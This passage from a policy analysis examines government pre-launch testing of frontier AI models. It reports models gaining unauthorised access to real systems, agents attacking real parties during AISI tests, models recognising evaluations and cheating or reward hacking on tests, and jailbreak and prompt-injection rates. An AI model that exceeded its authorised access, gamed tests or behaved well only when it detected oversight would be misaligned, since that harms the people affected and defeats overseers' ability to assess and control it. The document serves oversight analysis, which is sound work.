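AISI publishes more, but not everything. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted 22 anonymised models that AISI had evaluated, but only two detailed published evaluations. Some results also come out after customers can already use the model. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days when AISI reported, on September 28, that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

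Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, as outside assessors.

Three yearly figures would make the value of these reviews much easier to judge: the number of serious flaws that testers found before launch, the number that developers fixed in time, and the number that testers missed but outsiders found later. The last figure matters because, although the US government and AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days of launch.

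### Accidents before any launch

A review tied to launch comes too late to prevent accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

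On June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by AI agents, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 had begun the day before. Officials were concentrating on a model that was about to go on sale, while the warning concerned tests inside the company.

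Anthropic has had similar problems. Besides the test model that submitted visa applications, the company on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To prevent such accidents, a government would have to supervise internal testing even when no launch is planned.

Government testing can cause accidents too. In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

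AISI found no harm from the activity and stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see everything the models could do. It has since tightened its rules on internet access and is adding live monitoring.

Thorough tests of dangerous abilities often require a model without its usual safeguards, so every additional agency or auditor that runs them is another place where an accident can happen. That is a reason to prefer testing by a few well-equipped laboratories over testing by many small auditors.

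### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can also mislead a reviewer. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

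Test environments can reveal a lot to the AI systems inside them. AISI reported in April that an AI agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures.

Models also cheat on tests by looking for ways to get the answer without doing the intended task. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it treats its measured rates as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, while holding back on purpose makes it look less skilled. AISI also found that how capable a model appears changes when testers let it use more computation.

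These problems weaken some results much more than others. If a model breaks into a well-defended system in a fair test, it has the skill, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A failure to break in is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with more computing or effort. Evidence of good behaviour is weaker still, because a model that detects signs of a test can behave well just to pass it. Tests of separate classifiers should be affected least, because those systems check requests and answers independently of how the main model behaves.

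A launch review can therefore show that a model is dangerous more reliably than it can show that a model is safe. In May, the White House considered requiring proof of safety before release, which testers cannot currently provide.

### Approval of a changing product

In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names as the July versions, which some of its products still used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company rated the new versions in the same risk classes and gave them the same safeguards. A customer who knew only that the government had tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" could not tell whether it had tested the July or the August version.

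Safeguards change as well. OpenAI said in July that it was starting with strict filters and would reduce their effect on harmless users over time. This is reasonable, but a reviewer who approves the July filters is approving settings the company already plans to change.

Requiring a new approval for every change would be worse, because companies often change safeguards to block a newly discovered jailbreak. A better rule would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and require a new test only when they loosen safeguards or make the model considerably more capable. Officials would need to check whether companies describe their changes honestly.

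OpenAI and Anthropic say that continuing cooperation finds more than a single test before launch. They have an interest in avoiding a pre-launch review that could delay their products, but their experience supports the claim, since CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws when the product was already on sale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want extensive testing before and after launch.

### Attackers can choose another model

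In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that an attacker's cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

If a strict review made the best-protected of these models twice as expensive to jailbreak, a criminal who wanted help with ordinary ransomware would still use the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. Fixing a single flaw in the weak models would not stop this either. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

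Switching to a less protected model helps an attacker only if that model can do the job. An attacker who needs to find unknown flaws in a bank's software may have no substitute for the most capable model, so it makes sense to review that model strictly while it is ahead. For more common kinds of attack, the public would gain more from better safeguards on the least protected models. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that a regulator could require without waiting for new research, because it is based entirely on defences that some developers already use.

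Signing up for government tests doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google DeepMind and xAI, which make Gemini and Grok, signed new testing agreements with CAISI in May, two months before FAR.AI published its results. The public record doesn't show whether CAISI tested these versions, or what it told the companies.

Open-weight models are harder for pre-launch review to cover. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Strict review of closed American models may therefore delay attackers by only a few months. The delay may be shorter if an open-weight developer makes a sudden advance, as Zhipu did in September with GLM-5.3.

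Governments can still test foreign models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and then warn hospitals and banks. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, according to NIST. It later assessed Kimi K3 with AISI, and the two found the model less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

Independent testers can compare models from every country and publish the results. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

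Google did much better on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Testers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. A single pass mark would hide such differences. Prompt injection matters most to a business that lets a model read emails from strangers, while reward hacking matters more to one that uses a model to write and test software.

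Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it is developing benchmarks with Nvidia. Its tracker comes too late to stop a launch, but it covers models that American launch reviews leave out.

### What delays and tests have cost

The table separates measured costs from expected ones. It includes the June recall, which caused the longest disruption so far, although it was not a launch review.

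| Cost | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 offline | Almost 19 days, for all users | Measured; caused by the recall |
| Mythos 5 offline | Two weeks for more than 100 US organisations, longer for other partners | Measured; caused by the recall |
| GPT-5.6 withheld from the public | 13 days, while about 20 companies had access | Measured; caused by the government's request |
| OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | More than 700,000 GPU hours | Measured; part of the company's own testing |
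| Safe biology prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to answer properly | 1% | Measured by SecureBio |
| Harmless coding requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocks | More than before, but Anthropic gives no rate | Reported, not quantified |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A limit, not a measured delay |
| An outside assessor for the NSA's tests | Extra time and resources, with no estimate | Predicted |

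False alarms are probably the most poorly measured drawback. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some harmless users. It lets people retry a blocked request on a weaker model, much as Anthropic does for Fable 5. This helps a programmer fixing a website, but not a defender who needs the stronger model to find a difficult flaw.

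The false alarm rate can be as low as SecureBio's 1%, but the safeguards that achieved this also let through a third of the high-risk prompts. To measure this trade-off, companies could have specialists check a random sample of blocked requests, then publish the share that were harmless. Officials who demand stricter filters could then see what they are asking ordinary users to give up.

Testing that is cheap for a large developer is expensive for a small agency. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, OpenAI's automated search would have cost about $1.4 million, or about a seventh of CAISI's annual budget. Staff are also scarce. Anthropic moved people from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch to double the number working on its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists thinks an outside assessor for the NSA would be affordable because the research centres it has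 in mind already have secure facilities and trained staff, but it gives no cost estimate.

Nobody has measured what defenders lost while they waited for GPT-5.6. Open-source maintainers were slow to patch the bugs that Mythos Preview found, so the loss may have been small for most organisations. But a few well-staffed security teams could probably have made good use of earlier access.

### Thirty days at the pace of 2026

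A 30-day review that began only when a model was otherwise ready would be long compared with the time between launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, so the review would have taken more than half of that time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, about eleven weeks apart on average, and 30 days is roughly two fifths of that.

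The delay would be much shorter if the government tested a model at the same time as other testers. OpenAI's private testers got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3. If government testers had started a 30-day review that day, they would have finished on July 3, six days before the public launch. The preview for selected partners would have started a week late, but the public would not have waited any longer.

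This works only if the developer has a nearly finished model a month before launch. If it keeps changing the model, the testers have to repeat some of their work. A small agency could also fall behind when several companies submit models in the same month, which is likely if they are racing each other.

A thirty-day delay also uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time before open-weight models catch up, which AISI measured at four to seven months. If open-weight models are four months behind, a hospital outside the trusted group would have three months instead of four to find its weak points with the new model before attackers could download one of similar ability. The loss would be smaller if foreign developers rely partly on distilling American models, because a later launch would delay them too.
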